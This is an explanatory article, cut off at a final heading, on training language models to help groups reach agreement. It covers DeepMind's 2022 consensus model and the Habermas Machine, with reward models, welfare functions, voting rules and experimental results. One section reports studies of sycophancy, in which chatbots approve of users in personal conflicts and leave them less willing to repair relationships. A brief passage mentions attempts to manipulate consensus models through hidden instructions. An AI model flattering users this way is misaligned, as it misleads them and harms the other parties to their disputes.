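# Training language models to help groups of people cooperate

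## What it means to train a model for a group

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They usually serve one person at a time, but researchers have also tried to build models that help several people reach agreement. In a typical set-up, five people disagree about a policy, such as whether to lower the speed limit on local roads. Each writes a short paragraph giving a view and some reasons, and one model takes all five paragraphs as input. It could then draft a statement for the five to sign, ask them questions while they talk, or propose a compromise. The model's training determines what it does, and its developers must define agreement before they can judge whether it does well.

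### Training for one typical user

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its billions of internal numbers by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers then change how it behaves through a smaller round of training called fine-tuning.

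Much fine-tuning relies on human ratings. People see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Nobody can rate every reply a model might produce, so developers train another model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. It takes in a request x and a reply y and returns one number, r(x, y). In the usual formulation, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

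P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

Equal scores give an even chance, and the chance approaches certainty as the gap between the scores widens. Developers then train the language model to give replies that score highly.

The score r(x, y) doesn't depend on who is rating. Suppose three raters in five prefer A and two prefer B. The best fit treats their disagreement only as noise and puts A's score about 0.4 above B's. Fine-tuning against that score then pushes the model towards A for everybody, including the two who preferred B.

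In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described this as aligning a model with a "prototypical user". They thought the assumption reasonable for summarising an article, where the article's facts settle what belongs in the summary, but it fails on questions where people hold different values. They instead trained a personalised reward model, which takes a person's written opinion as an additional input and predicts how much that person would agree with a given statement.

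Fitting a model to a group takes more than personalisation. A chatbot that knows each user's tastes well could give the five people five different answers about speed limits and please all of them without resolving their dispute. For the model to serve the group, someone must also decide how to combine five predicted scores into one choice. Better prediction cannot settle that, because it is partly a question of fairness.

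### Four things called agreement

People use the word "agreement" for several outcomes, and success at one can go along with failure at another.

- The members may come to hold the same stance. All five now want the lower limit, or all five oppose it. Researchers can check this by asking each person's position before and after.
- They may endorse a shared text. Each says that a statement is acceptable, perhaps strongly so, while still holding the stance they started with.
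- They may accept a deal. This is the usual sense in mediation, which Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988), in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, define as any effort by a third party to help disputants reach an agreement. A deal settles who will do what, and a person can accept one without liking it, because having no deal would be worse.
- They may reach a correct joint decision. Whether a lower limit would reduce injuries on a particular road has an answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion, and five people can be unanimous and wrong about it.

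Bakker and colleagues recorded the first two separately. Before writing anything, participants rated the question rephrased as a plain declarative sentence ("We should..."). Later they rated each of the model's statements on a separate seven-point scale.

One of their examples shows why the separation matters. On speed limits, one participant wanted reductions because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones reduced, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. A third was mostly content with the current limits. The model's statement was that current limits are appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of speeding. It included no reductions, though two of the three people had wanted at least some limits lowered. All three might still endorse it, since each could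 find part of their own view in it. But high ratings would not show that anyone had changed their mind, let alone that the current limits are right.

### Mediators, facilitators and the private caucus

A mediator model takes in each member's views and proposes wording or terms meant to be acceptable to all. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested on small groups in Britain. A facilitator intervenes in a live discussion by summarising or prompting, but does not write the agreement. It may follow fixed rules or learn from data when to step in. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the Habermas Machine from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the same distinction, leaving tasks such as sharing out speaking time to another system or a human moderator.

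Human mediators often meet each party privately, which they call caucusing. Welton and colleagues observed 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York and coded what people said. The disputes were between neighbours, relatives, former partners and others, over matters such as money, property and visiting schedules. In private sessions the disputants showed less direct hostility, gave more information and proposed more new options than when both sides were in the room. They were also especially likely to promote their own position and disparage the other party. Mediators asked for more information and pressed harder for new ideas in private, but they were less strictly neutral and gave more support to the side that had brought the complaint.

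Some of the dangers arise because the other party is absent. Nobody is there to correct a false account, and the person in the room may win the mediator over. In *The case for private caucus*, Jerome (2017) reports critics' further complaint that caucusing keeps the parties from learning each other's interests and gives the mediator full control over the flow of information.

That complaint applies more strongly to a model like the Habermas Machine. The New York mediators used caucuses alongside joint sessions, where each side could answer the other. Participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure never interact directly, so they learn about one another largely through the model's drafts. The Knight Institute essay says one advantage of this caucus mediation is that people may say what they really think when nobody in the group is watching. It also acknowledges that trust, empathy and reciprocity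 may suffer.

### When each side gets the answer it likes

Talking to a chatbot about a quarrel is much like a caucus, a mediator's private meeting with one party, but with no joint session afterward. The user tells the story, the other party can't correct it, and only the user rates the reply. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the preference data developers use for fine-tuning implicitly rewards it.

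*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) reports two experiments on what such replies do to people in a conflict. In one, 804 people each read an everyday dispute and imagined themselves as the person who had posted it. The four disputes used were adapted from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all four, while OpenAI's model GPT-4o had judged the poster not to be at fault. Participants were randomly assigned to read either a reply that approved of the poster's behaviour or one that matched the forum's verdict. They then rated how right they had been, and whether they should apologise, do something to make the situation better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness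 to repair the conflict. It was 28% lower after the approving reply, a difference of about one and a half points on a seven-point scale.

In the live experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower (about half a point) with the approving version, and people's belief that they were in the right was 25% higher. The approving version mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason. Participants still rated its replies as better and were more inclined to use it again, so training on user ratings would reward the version that left people less willing to make up.

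The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds a third experiment, in which 801 people read replies labelled as coming from a human or from an AI. Willingness to repair was 21% lower after approving replies, and the label did not significantly change this effect. In an exploratory analysis of the letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

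These figures all compare approval with disapproval. Nobody in the experiments received a neutral reply, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. The researchers had difficulty writing neutral replies because readers often took them as approval. The participants all lived in the United States, and the main outcome was a stated intention to apologize rather than an actual apology.

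The experiments also follow only one side of each conflict. If both sides consult a flattering model, each may come back satisfied with the advice, surer of being right and less willing to give way. This is an inference, but *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) provides some evidence on how often a model would clear both parties. The study used 1,000 conflicts, each written up from both sides, and required a one-word verdict on whether the narrator was at fault. DeepSeek's V4-Flash model cleared both sides in 43% of cases through its consumer website and in 82.3% through the interface that software developers use. A one-word verdict is cruder than ordinary advice, which might mention the other person's point of view. Still, the two verdicts can't both guide a settlement, and they go unreconciled when a model serves each user separately.

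### Earlier work on human cooperation

The wider research programme is older than the work with language models. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out an agenda for AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It covered tools for human groups as well as machines that can themselves cooperate. The paper also warned that people can use skill at cooperation to exclude outsiders, and that some cooperative abilities are close to coercive ones.

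DeepMind researchers then trained systems that did not use language to help groups of people playing for real money. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error towards a numerical goal. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four paid into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule shared it out. The researchers trained the rule to win votes from simulated players that imitated human behaviour. Real players then preferred it to equal shares (66.2% of votes), to shares in proportion to the amount paid in (60.8%), and, more narrowly, to shares in proportion to the fraction of their money each player had put in (54.5%). When starting wealth was most unequal, it did not reliably beat the last of these. A rival rule, trained on simulated players that only maximised their own returns, paid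 mostly the three poorer players, so the richest player stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off.

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) studied groups of 16 players. Each round, players chose whether to pay a cost to benefit their neighbours, the players they were linked to. A trained planner recommended which links to make or break, and the players could refuse. In the final round, the cooperation rate was 77.7% with the trained planner, 61.2% with a hand-written rule that separated cooperators from free riders, and 42.8% when the links never changed. The trained planner tended to place free riders in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators.

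### Four positions

Votes and cooperative choices are easy to count, but researchers disagree about what training should count when the group produces a written agreement. They hold four broad positions. Bakker and colleagues, like the team behind the Habermas Machine, would train a mediator to write the statement that the group as a whole endorses most. Others focus on the rule that selects the statements, and want it to guarantee each sizeable faction a say in the result. Supporters of facilitation would have models help people talk to each other and let the people write any agreement themselves. Critics deny that agreement should be the target, and *Computation and Deliberation*, a response to the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM, argues for AI that supports the human and relational side of democratic participation.

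## Training a model to write a statement the whole group endorses

The DeepMind researchers who built the best-known mediators, among them Michiel Bakker, Michael Henry Tessler and Christopher Summerfield, treat agreement largely as a problem of finding wording that everyone can accept. Five people who disagree about speed limits may still all accept some paragraph about them, and a model can draft and compare many paragraphs in seconds. On this view, the model doesn't need its own position on speed limits. Bakker and colleagues wrote that they trained their model to write statements from whatever opinions a group supplied, not to adopt a position or persuade anyone of one.

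No outside source settles what a statement about taxing the rich should contain, so the researchers based a statement's legitimacy on whether the group's members accept it after giving their opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay by many of the same researchers, adds that people can accept a proposition for a discussion without holding it as a deep personal belief. A statement might also set out what the group still disagrees about. The essay treats the model's text as a proposal that members can criticise, revise or reject.

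### From written opinions to a chosen statement

Bakker and colleagues started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They wrote 152 questions about British politics and had the model generate thousands more, such as whether to tax sugary drinks or renationalise the railways. They removed questions that made no sense, needed specialist knowledge or seemed likely to draw out extremist views. They set aside 302 of the remaining 2,922 questions, on separate topics, to test whether the finished system could handle unfamiliar subjects.

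Altogether 3,211 people in the UK took part, in 746 groups. Once the system was running, each question went through these steps:

1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The language model took in the question and the opinions, and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. The personalised reward model scored every candidate for every member, working from one member's opinion at a time. With five members and 16 candidates, this made 80 scores.
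4. A social welfare function, which is a formula for turning the members' scores into one score for the group, rated each candidate.
5. The candidate with the highest group score went to the members, along with statements from other batches or rival models.
6. The members rated every statement twice, for agreement and for quality, on seven-point scales.
7. The researchers retrained both models on the ratings and repeated the process with new participants.

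In the first round, Chinchilla had only been pretrained, so the researchers gave it the beginning of a document to continue. The text described a citizens' jury, listed the question and the members' opinions, and stopped where the jury's consensus view would come next. Participants rated the model's continuations, and those ratings became the first training data.

The researchers trained the reward model on pairs of statements that a member had rated more than a point apart. For each pair, they trained it to give the higher-rated statement a higher score for anyone with that member's opinion. As in an ordinary reward model, the predicted preference depended on the gap between the two scores, but the scores also depended on the member's opinion, so the model could rank the same two statements differently for different members. The researchers excluded about a third of the training participants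 because their first and second ratings of the same statements didn't match well enough. They stopped after two rounds, with 10,434 usable pairs, because collecting more data was expensive and the second round had improved the models only a little.

During training, the system also left out some opinions without the group's knowledge. In a group of five, it wrote two statements from all five opinions, two from four of them and two from three, and everybody rated all six. This trained the language model on groups of different sizes. It also produced ratings from people whose opinions had been left out of a statement, and the researchers later used these ratings as a test.

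### Why the writing model learned from quality ratings

To fine-tune the model that wrote the statements, the researchers showed it good examples of its own earlier work. They chose these by quality and ignored agreement. The instructions told participants that a high-quality statement should be clear and coherent and should justify its position, however much they agreed with it. According to the paper's appendix, a statement qualified if its average quality rating was above 5 out of 7, the cut-off that worked best of the several they tried. (The main text gives a stricter figure of 6 or higher.)

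The researchers ignored agreement ratings when training the writing model because they wanted its drafts to keep a range of stances, so that the reward model would have real alternatives to choose between. Suppose a group that likes sugar taxes gives high agreement ratings to a statement supporting one. A writing model trained on those ratings might draft statements in favour of sugar taxes even for groups that oppose them. Agreement depends on who is in the group, so the researchers left it to the part of the system that takes each member's opinion into account.

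The separation isn't perfect. Bakker and colleagues warn that people may rate the quality of a statement higher because they agree with it, or be impressed by confident writing. Members who write with more authority could then have more influence on the result.

The researchers could instead have used reinforcement learning to train the writing model directly towards a high group score, but choosing among finished drafts let them change the welfare function later without retraining anything. They also considered training the model on example answers by expert human writers. They decided against it because earlier work on summarisation had found that a model trained this way can imitate its examples, including the poor ones, at the expense of the real goal.

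### Combining the members' scores

The reward model's output still leaves a choice about fairness. Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions from economics, in which u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted scores and α is a number that sets how much inequality between members matters:

W_α(u₁, …, uₙ) = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary mean, which economists call the utilitarian rule. When α is 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) is used instead. As α rises further, low scores count for more. When α is infinite, only the lowest score counts. This rule is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off person's position as good as possible.

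Suppose five members rate two statements on the seven-point agreement scale. Four strongly agree with statement A and one strongly disagrees, so its scores are 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1. All five somewhat agree with statement B, so each gives it a 5.

| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 5.8 | 5 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | about 4.7 | 5 | B |
| Minimum (α = ∞) | 1 | 5 | B |

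The choice changes from A to B when α is about 0.81. Whether α should be above or below that value depends on how much four people's enthusiasm should count against one person's strong objection. The researchers drew α at random from a range so that the system would be trained on statements chosen under many versions of the rule. Their main results use the mean.

The formula also assumes that scores are comparable between people, so that one member's 7 means as much as another's. The training comparisons don't guarantee this, because each one concerns two statements and a single person. Adding the same amount to all of that person's scores therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. If we add 5 to both of the fifth member's scores in the example, the model still predicts the same strong preference for B, and the gap between the two means stays at 0.8. But A's lowest score is now 6 and B's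 is still 5, so the minimum rule switches to A. The rules meant to protect the unhappiest member thus depend on scores being comparable between people, which the reward model wasn't directly trained to ensure.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Bakker and colleagues compared the full system with versions of Chinchilla that were only prompted, and participants preferred the full system's statements more than 70% of the time. In a follow-up with 224 people, they preferred its statements in 79.9% of comparisons when the prompt included worked examples and 82.0% when it didn't. A fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters beat both prompted versions of the 70-billion-parameter model about 75% of the time, although the larger model had helped produce the smaller model's training data. Most of the improvement in agreement came from fine-tuning the model that writes the statements. Choosing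 among 16 drafts instead of taking the first added a smaller but statistically significant improvement.

The researchers also showed members each other's opinions alongside the model's statements. On average, members rated the model's statements above the other members' opinions 78% of the time, and they preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time. This was a fairly easy comparison for the model, since members had written their opinions to explain their own views and had no reason to look for common ground.

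In about half of the rounds, which were classed as divisive, members started out on both sides of the proposal. The full system produced at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of these rounds, compared with 31.6% and 33.8% for the prompted models and 31.9% for the fine-tuned writer without the selection step. The full training procedure therefore added seven to nine percentage points over prompting alone.

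In one printed example, four people who could not agree unanimously discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. One wanted a ban everywhere, and the others thought a ban at home impractical or intrusive, though two of them worried about children. The chosen statement supported banning smoking in public places but not in the home, because the home is a private space. Two members strongly agreed with it, one somewhat agreed, and the person who wanted the ban somewhat disagreed. Another statement, from the fine-tuned model without the selection step, proposed a ban only where there were children. Every member rated it lower than the chosen statement, although it may look like more of a compromise.

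Another example, which the researchers picked at random from the divisive questions, asked whether the government should subsidise house prices. The model opened with a sentence in favour and then copied one participant's opinion almost word for word, including a remark about not wanting a "handout to the idle", although another member of the group had opposed subsidies altogether. A system built to find shared wording may put "we believe" in front of one member's wording.

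The model used what the members of each group had written, rather than just producing pleasant statements that almost anyone in Britain would accept. The researchers tested this by secretly withholding some members' opinions from the model. On average, those members rated its statements 0.47 points lower for agreement than members whose opinions it had received, though their quality ratings did not differ significantly. The difference in agreement is modest on a seven-point scale, so much of the statements' appeal may have been general. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know exactly why people preferred the model's statements.

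The most puzzling result was that no welfare function reliably did best by its own measure. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed groups statements chosen by the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum, then calculated each group's welfare from its actual ratings. The only difference larger than chance would explain was that statements chosen by the mean did better for the least satisfied member than statements chosen by the minimum, which was meant to please that member.

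Bakker and colleagues suggest that the mean rule already raised the lowest ratings, so the other rules could add little. Statements like A and B in the example above may also have been rare among 16 drafts from one model. And if the reward model's scores weren't comparable between people, the minimum rule may often have protected the wrong person. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Changing α in this system did not give operators the control over fairness that the formula seems to offer.

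### From a formula to a simulated election

The Habermas Machine also drafts many statements and predicts who would like them, but it replaces the welfare function with a vote. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it uses two versions of Chinchilla. One has 70 billion parameters and writes the statements, and the other has 1.4 billion and predicts people's preferences. The training data came from 2,473 people, who discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplementary materials, the researchers fine-tuned the writing model in three rounds and again selected its examples by quality.

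The writing model still produces 16 candidates. For each member, the reward model now predicts a ranking of all 16, and the system combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule. This rule compares every pair of statements by counting how many members rank one above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins. If there is a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the rule compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest win.

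*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives two reasons for replacing scores with rankings, which record only the order of each member's preferences. Adding up scores requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are, which is questionable, and it could reward members who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. The explainer says the researchers also chose the Schulze method because it resists strategic voting, although the essay still lists insincere opinions as an unsolved problem.

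The rule also handles near-duplicates, which matter a great deal when one model writes all the candidates. Suppose three members of a group of five favour a sugar tax and two oppose it, and the model drafts three almost identical statements for the tax and one against. If each member voted only for their favourite, the three supporters might each choose a different version, and the statement against the tax would win with two votes to one for each of the others. Under the Schulze method, each of the three versions beats the statement against the tax by three to two, so one of them wins. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones.

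Ignoring the strength of preferences can disadvantage a minority with strong objections. In the earlier example, four of the five members rank A above B, so A wins the vote four to one. A would still win if those four gave it only a 6, even though the two statements would then have the same mean. The vote counts the fifth member's strong objection the same as a slight preference for B. The essay points out that designers could use a different voting rule to give minorities more weight, and other researchers have looked for rules with formal guarantees.

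### A round of critiques

The Habermas Machine also lets participants object through written critiques. Participants first rank several statements, each the winner of its own simulated election. The same voting rule, applied to these real rankings, picks one statement, and each participant privately writes a critique of it. The writing model receives the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement, and drafts revised versions, which go through the same simulated election. Participants rank the revised statements that win, then choose between the best of them and the original winner. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and participants usually preferred the revised statement.

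The critiques give the system information that the 2022 model did not have. An opinion written in advance may omit an important point, and a member may discover an objection only after reading a draft. For example, someone who opposes a sugar tax might accept a statement supporting one if it specified how the money would be used. The 2022 system could record only that this person disagreed, and it could not use that information on the same question.

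*habermas machine* follows one group through the process on compulsory voting. The first winning statement acknowledged some possible benefits but mainly opposed compulsion. It also proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. The revised versions changed only small details. By the end, four of the five members opposed fining people who don't vote, and the fifth still dissented.

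A human mediator might well have made the same kind of suggestion, but it doesn't fit easily with the idea that the model only puts into words what the members already think. Members can criticise a new proposal or vote against it, but the model has still partly set the agenda.

The simulated election also relies on guesses. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers how people feel about the candidate statements, while some other systems ask them directly. Members do vote on the few statements they see, but the reward model has already eliminated the rest. If it predicts some people's preferences less accurately, for example because they write in non-standard English, their simulated votes will represent them less well. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests showing members the predictions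 so that they can correct them. It also reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to high endorsement, so errors at this stage could matter a good deal.

### What researchers have tried with newer models

Both systems are now technically outdated. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and the prompted versions that lost to the trained ones were at a particular disadvantage because they had not been trained to follow instructions. A user can now give a modern chatbot the five opinions and ask for a statement that everyone could accept. The published results do not show that special training would still improve on that.

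Tessler and colleagues made one comparison with a larger model of the time, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given a question and a person's opinion, Gemini had to predict how that person would rank a set of statements. *habermas machine* reports that it did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, which had learned from thousands of real rankings, while Gemini had only a prompt. This is good evidence that data on people's actual preferences mattered more than model size in 2024. But the comparison didn't test how well Gemini could write the statements, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model too.

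DeepMind has also released code for a Habermas Machine that uses prompts instead of fine-tuning. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, and compared it with their own method, which applies a fairness rule as it writes the statement. It represents each member by a copy of the model prompted with that member's opinion. At each word, the system checks how probable each possible continuation is under each copy. Following the minimum rule from the welfare formula, it keeps the four partial statements that score highest for whichever member each suits least, then extends them and repeats.

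Blair and Larson scored each statement by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. They used the highest perplexity among the members' copies of the model. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, their best search method averaged 2.87, choosing the best of four ordinary drafts averaged 6.35, and the prompted Habermas Machine averaged 9.67. The original Habermas Machine's statements did worst, at 15.69.

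These figures overstate the new method's advantage, because it searched for text with a low score on this very measure, and the Llama model that wrote the new statements also did the scoring. Blair and Larson suggest that the original statements may have scored badly because a different model wrote them. They tested a similar measure against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion and found a correlation they call "somewhat low", though it rose as the model received more of each person's opinion. The participants in the original discussions never rated the new statements, so the experiment can't show whether the least satisfied member of a real group would be happier with them.

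More recent work uses reinforcement learning, which Bakker's team had chosen not to use. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) uses it with data from a 2023 deliberation in the UK, mainly to make consensus-writing models harder for participants to manipulate by hiding instructions in their opinions.

Newer models can also take in far more text: the 2022 system had room for only a handful of opinions, while Tessler and colleagues estimated that Gemini 1.5 could fit a thousand. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that optimising for endorsement in such a large group might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether a statement drew on opinions that nobody had expressed. The essay proposes dividing a thousand residents into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then looking for agreement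 among groups of ten tables and finally among those groups. People could inspect the statements at every level. But a minority spread thinly across the tables might lose at each one, and its views would then never appear in the later rounds. The essay presents the scheme as still to be tested.

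## What the Habermas Machine experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the UK, in groups of five or fewer, and published the results in Science in October 2024. Hopes of mediating among thousands of people rest for now on experiments with groups this small. Participants considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, privatise the National Health Service or use monkeys in medical research. They ranked the group statements and gave their stance on each question before and after the process, so the researchers could measure both whether people liked the text and whether they changed their minds.

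### The contest with human mediators

In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues formed about 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. That person read the other five members' opinions and wrote a group statement, and the Habermas Machine did the same. The members preferred the model's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also rated the model's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased.

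The model won narrowly, with 12 more wins than losses in every 100 comparisons, and the human mediators won nearly half. The mediators had some training and were paid for the task, but they weren't professionals, though *habermas machine* calls them untrained and notes that they came from the same pool as the other participants. A professional might have written better statements. But much of a professional's skill lies in asking questions and pressing for new ideas, as the mediators in western New York did in their private sessions, and this task didn't allow either.

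The human mediators also had no critique round, so they never learned what the members disliked about their statements. The comparison was fair in that respect, because the 56% figure is for the model's first statement, written before it received any critiques. But the comparison can't show how well people would have revised their statements. The model also had the advantage of being able to write many drafts and choose among them, while each human wrote one statement.

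The model and the human mediators differed more clearly in speed. The model took seconds and the mediators took several minutes, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. The paper plays down the idea of "superhuman" mediation and puts more weight on saving time, treating people fairly and handling larger groups. A model that only matched a competent volunteer would still be useful to an organiser who had 500 groups and no volunteers to mediate them.

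Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that the model's statements presented the majority position better than the human ones did. The two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position, so the model's better ratings did not come from including minority views better.

### What the critiques added

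Participants usually preferred the statements that the model revised after their critiques, but they could have done so even if the revisions had made no use of those critiques. People tend to value what they have worked on, and they may expect a second draft to be better than the first.

To separate these explanations, Tessler and colleagues ran a control in which members wrote critiques as usual and saw a second set of statements, but the model wrote those statements without receiving the critiques. With effort held equal, the revised statements in the full procedure still earned more approval, so what people wrote in their critiques mattered.

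This is the best evidence that members had some control over the text. They could object to a particular sentence and get a version they liked better. The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024), an interview with the co-author Christopher Summerfield, describes a different test, in which the researchers gave the model silly messages that had nothing to do with the question. The model mostly ignored them. The researchers did not try extreme political messages or check whether the statements were factually accurate.

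### How far people's stances moved

To measure whether members came to hold the same stance, Tessler and colleagues used a group agreement index. It is the gap between the two sides as a percentage of the group:

index = 100 × (members on the larger side − members on the smaller side) / group size

On this index, a group of five scores 100 if it is unanimous, 60 if it splits four to one, and 20 if it splits three to two. One person moving from the minority to the majority therefore raises the score by 40 points.

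Across the experiments that used the full procedure, the index rose by about eight points on average. One person switching sides in a group of five changes the index by five times as much, so the average rise equals a net switch of one person for every five groups, or one person in 25. Taipei Times (2024) illustrates the same change in a whole population. If opinion starts evenly divided and four in every 100 people switch to the same side, the split becomes 54 to 46, a gap of eight points.

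The index measures only the balance between the sides. If a group is split three to two and one person moves from the larger side to the smaller, the majority reverses but the index stays at 20. The index also doesn't change when someone goes from strongly opposing a proposal to slightly opposing it. More people may therefore have reconsidered than the eight points suggest, since some switches could have cancelled out and some people could have shifted their views without switching sides.

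In the first cohort, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This is consistent with the eight-point rise in the average index, although it looks much larger. About 16 more groups in every 100 became unanimous. If each of those groups had five members and began with a single dissenter, those 16 people changing sides would raise the average index by about six points. Much of the eight-point rise may therefore have come from lone dissenters joining the other four, although some groups may have started more evenly divided.

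Tessler and colleagues also had some people read each other's opinions without any mediation, and agreement did not rise in these groups. So neither answering the same question twice nor learning what the others thought was enough to bring people together. Awareness of being outnumbered can't be the whole explanation of the main result either, because a lone dissenter who reads four opposing paragraphs knows that the rest of the group disagrees.

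The comparison does not show which part of the procedure caused the effect. People in the mediated groups read a text presented as the view of the whole group, but they also ranked statements and wrote critiques, which takes time and thought. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary calls the control groups "unmediated discussions", but people in those groups only read one another's paragraphs and could not ask questions or answer objections. The result therefore provides little evidence of how the Habermas Machine would compare with five people talking for 15 minutes.

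The movement also doesn't seem to depend on an AI writing the statement. *habermas machine* reports that human mediators raised group agreement by about as much as the model did. Participants liked the model's wording somewhat better, but it didn't lead more of them to change their minds. Something about working towards a shared statement may matter more than who drafts it.

The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that a political scientist at a talk in February 2025 asked Michael Henry Tessler how the method fared on deeply polarised topics such as Brexit. Tessler answered that the shifts in opinion were small but significant, and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected. An average across many questions will therefore overstate the effect a mediator could expect on the most entrenched ones.

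### Minority opinions in the text and in the outcome

A statement can win approval from most of a group by leaving out everyone else's views. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues divided each group into a majority and a minority by initial stance, then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions carried in the group statement. They used text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the researchers could estimate how close the statement was to each member's opinion.

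People in the minority made up 29% of participants. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, closely matching their share of the participants. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than their share. This was probably because those who liked the first statement least had the most to say about it, which gave the model more of their material to work with.

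Yet when people changed their stance, they moved more often towards the majority. The statements came to include more of the minority's views even as the minority shrank. These results are compatible because the embedding measures what a statement contains, not which side it supports. Summerfield told the Taipei Times that the model broadly respects the majority's view while trying not to make the minority "feel deeply disenfranchised".

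The movement towards the majority also follows largely from the rise in agreement. In a group split four to one, the index can rise only if the one dissenter joins the majority. In a group split three to two, it could also rise if two of the three crossed over, but that takes two people changing sides instead of one. The two results are therefore close to being the same finding, and anyone who welcomes the rise in agreement must accept most of the movement towards the majority. The researchers stressed that people who switched sides or had been undecided did not always move to the larger side.

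People in the minority may have been more willing to join the others once they saw that the group had taken their concerns seriously. Or a few sympathetic sentences may have made it easier for them to give in without gaining anything. The embeddings do not show which explanation is right, since both would produce a text with plenty of minority content and a group with fewer dissenters.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

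Most of the participants were volunteers from an online research platform, and few of those who supplied the training data were over 65. Tessler and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to consider a public question, usually over several days. The Sortition Foundation, which campaigns for choosing decision-makers this way, helped recruit the participants. They considered questions on topics from Brexit to universal childcare.

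Participants' views again tended to converge after mediation, and the system worked about as well for this sample as for the earlier ones. On five of the nine questions, separate groups also tended to shift in the same direction.

The groups were not in contact, so a shift in the same direction across them suggests that something influenced all of them. People may have heard the same good arguments in each group. If each group had just settled on whatever its own members favoured, some would have moved one way and some the other, and opinion across the whole assembly might barely have changed.

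However, the drift towards majorities could produce the same pattern. If 70% of the public supported universal childcare, about 84% of randomly drawn groups of five would have a majority in favour. Most groups would then move towards support even if people only ever moved towards their own group's majority and no argument was especially good. A third possibility is that the model was biased towards one answer and nudged every group towards it.

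The exercise also left out much of what happens in an ordinary assembly. Members did not hear from experts or question one another. Tessler conceded at the 2025 talk that the approach is "minimally deliberative", and Summerfield has said that it will never replace meeting face to face. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), makes the stronger objection that the design reduces participants to producing and evaluating opinions in private.

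### Did the model's own leanings move people?

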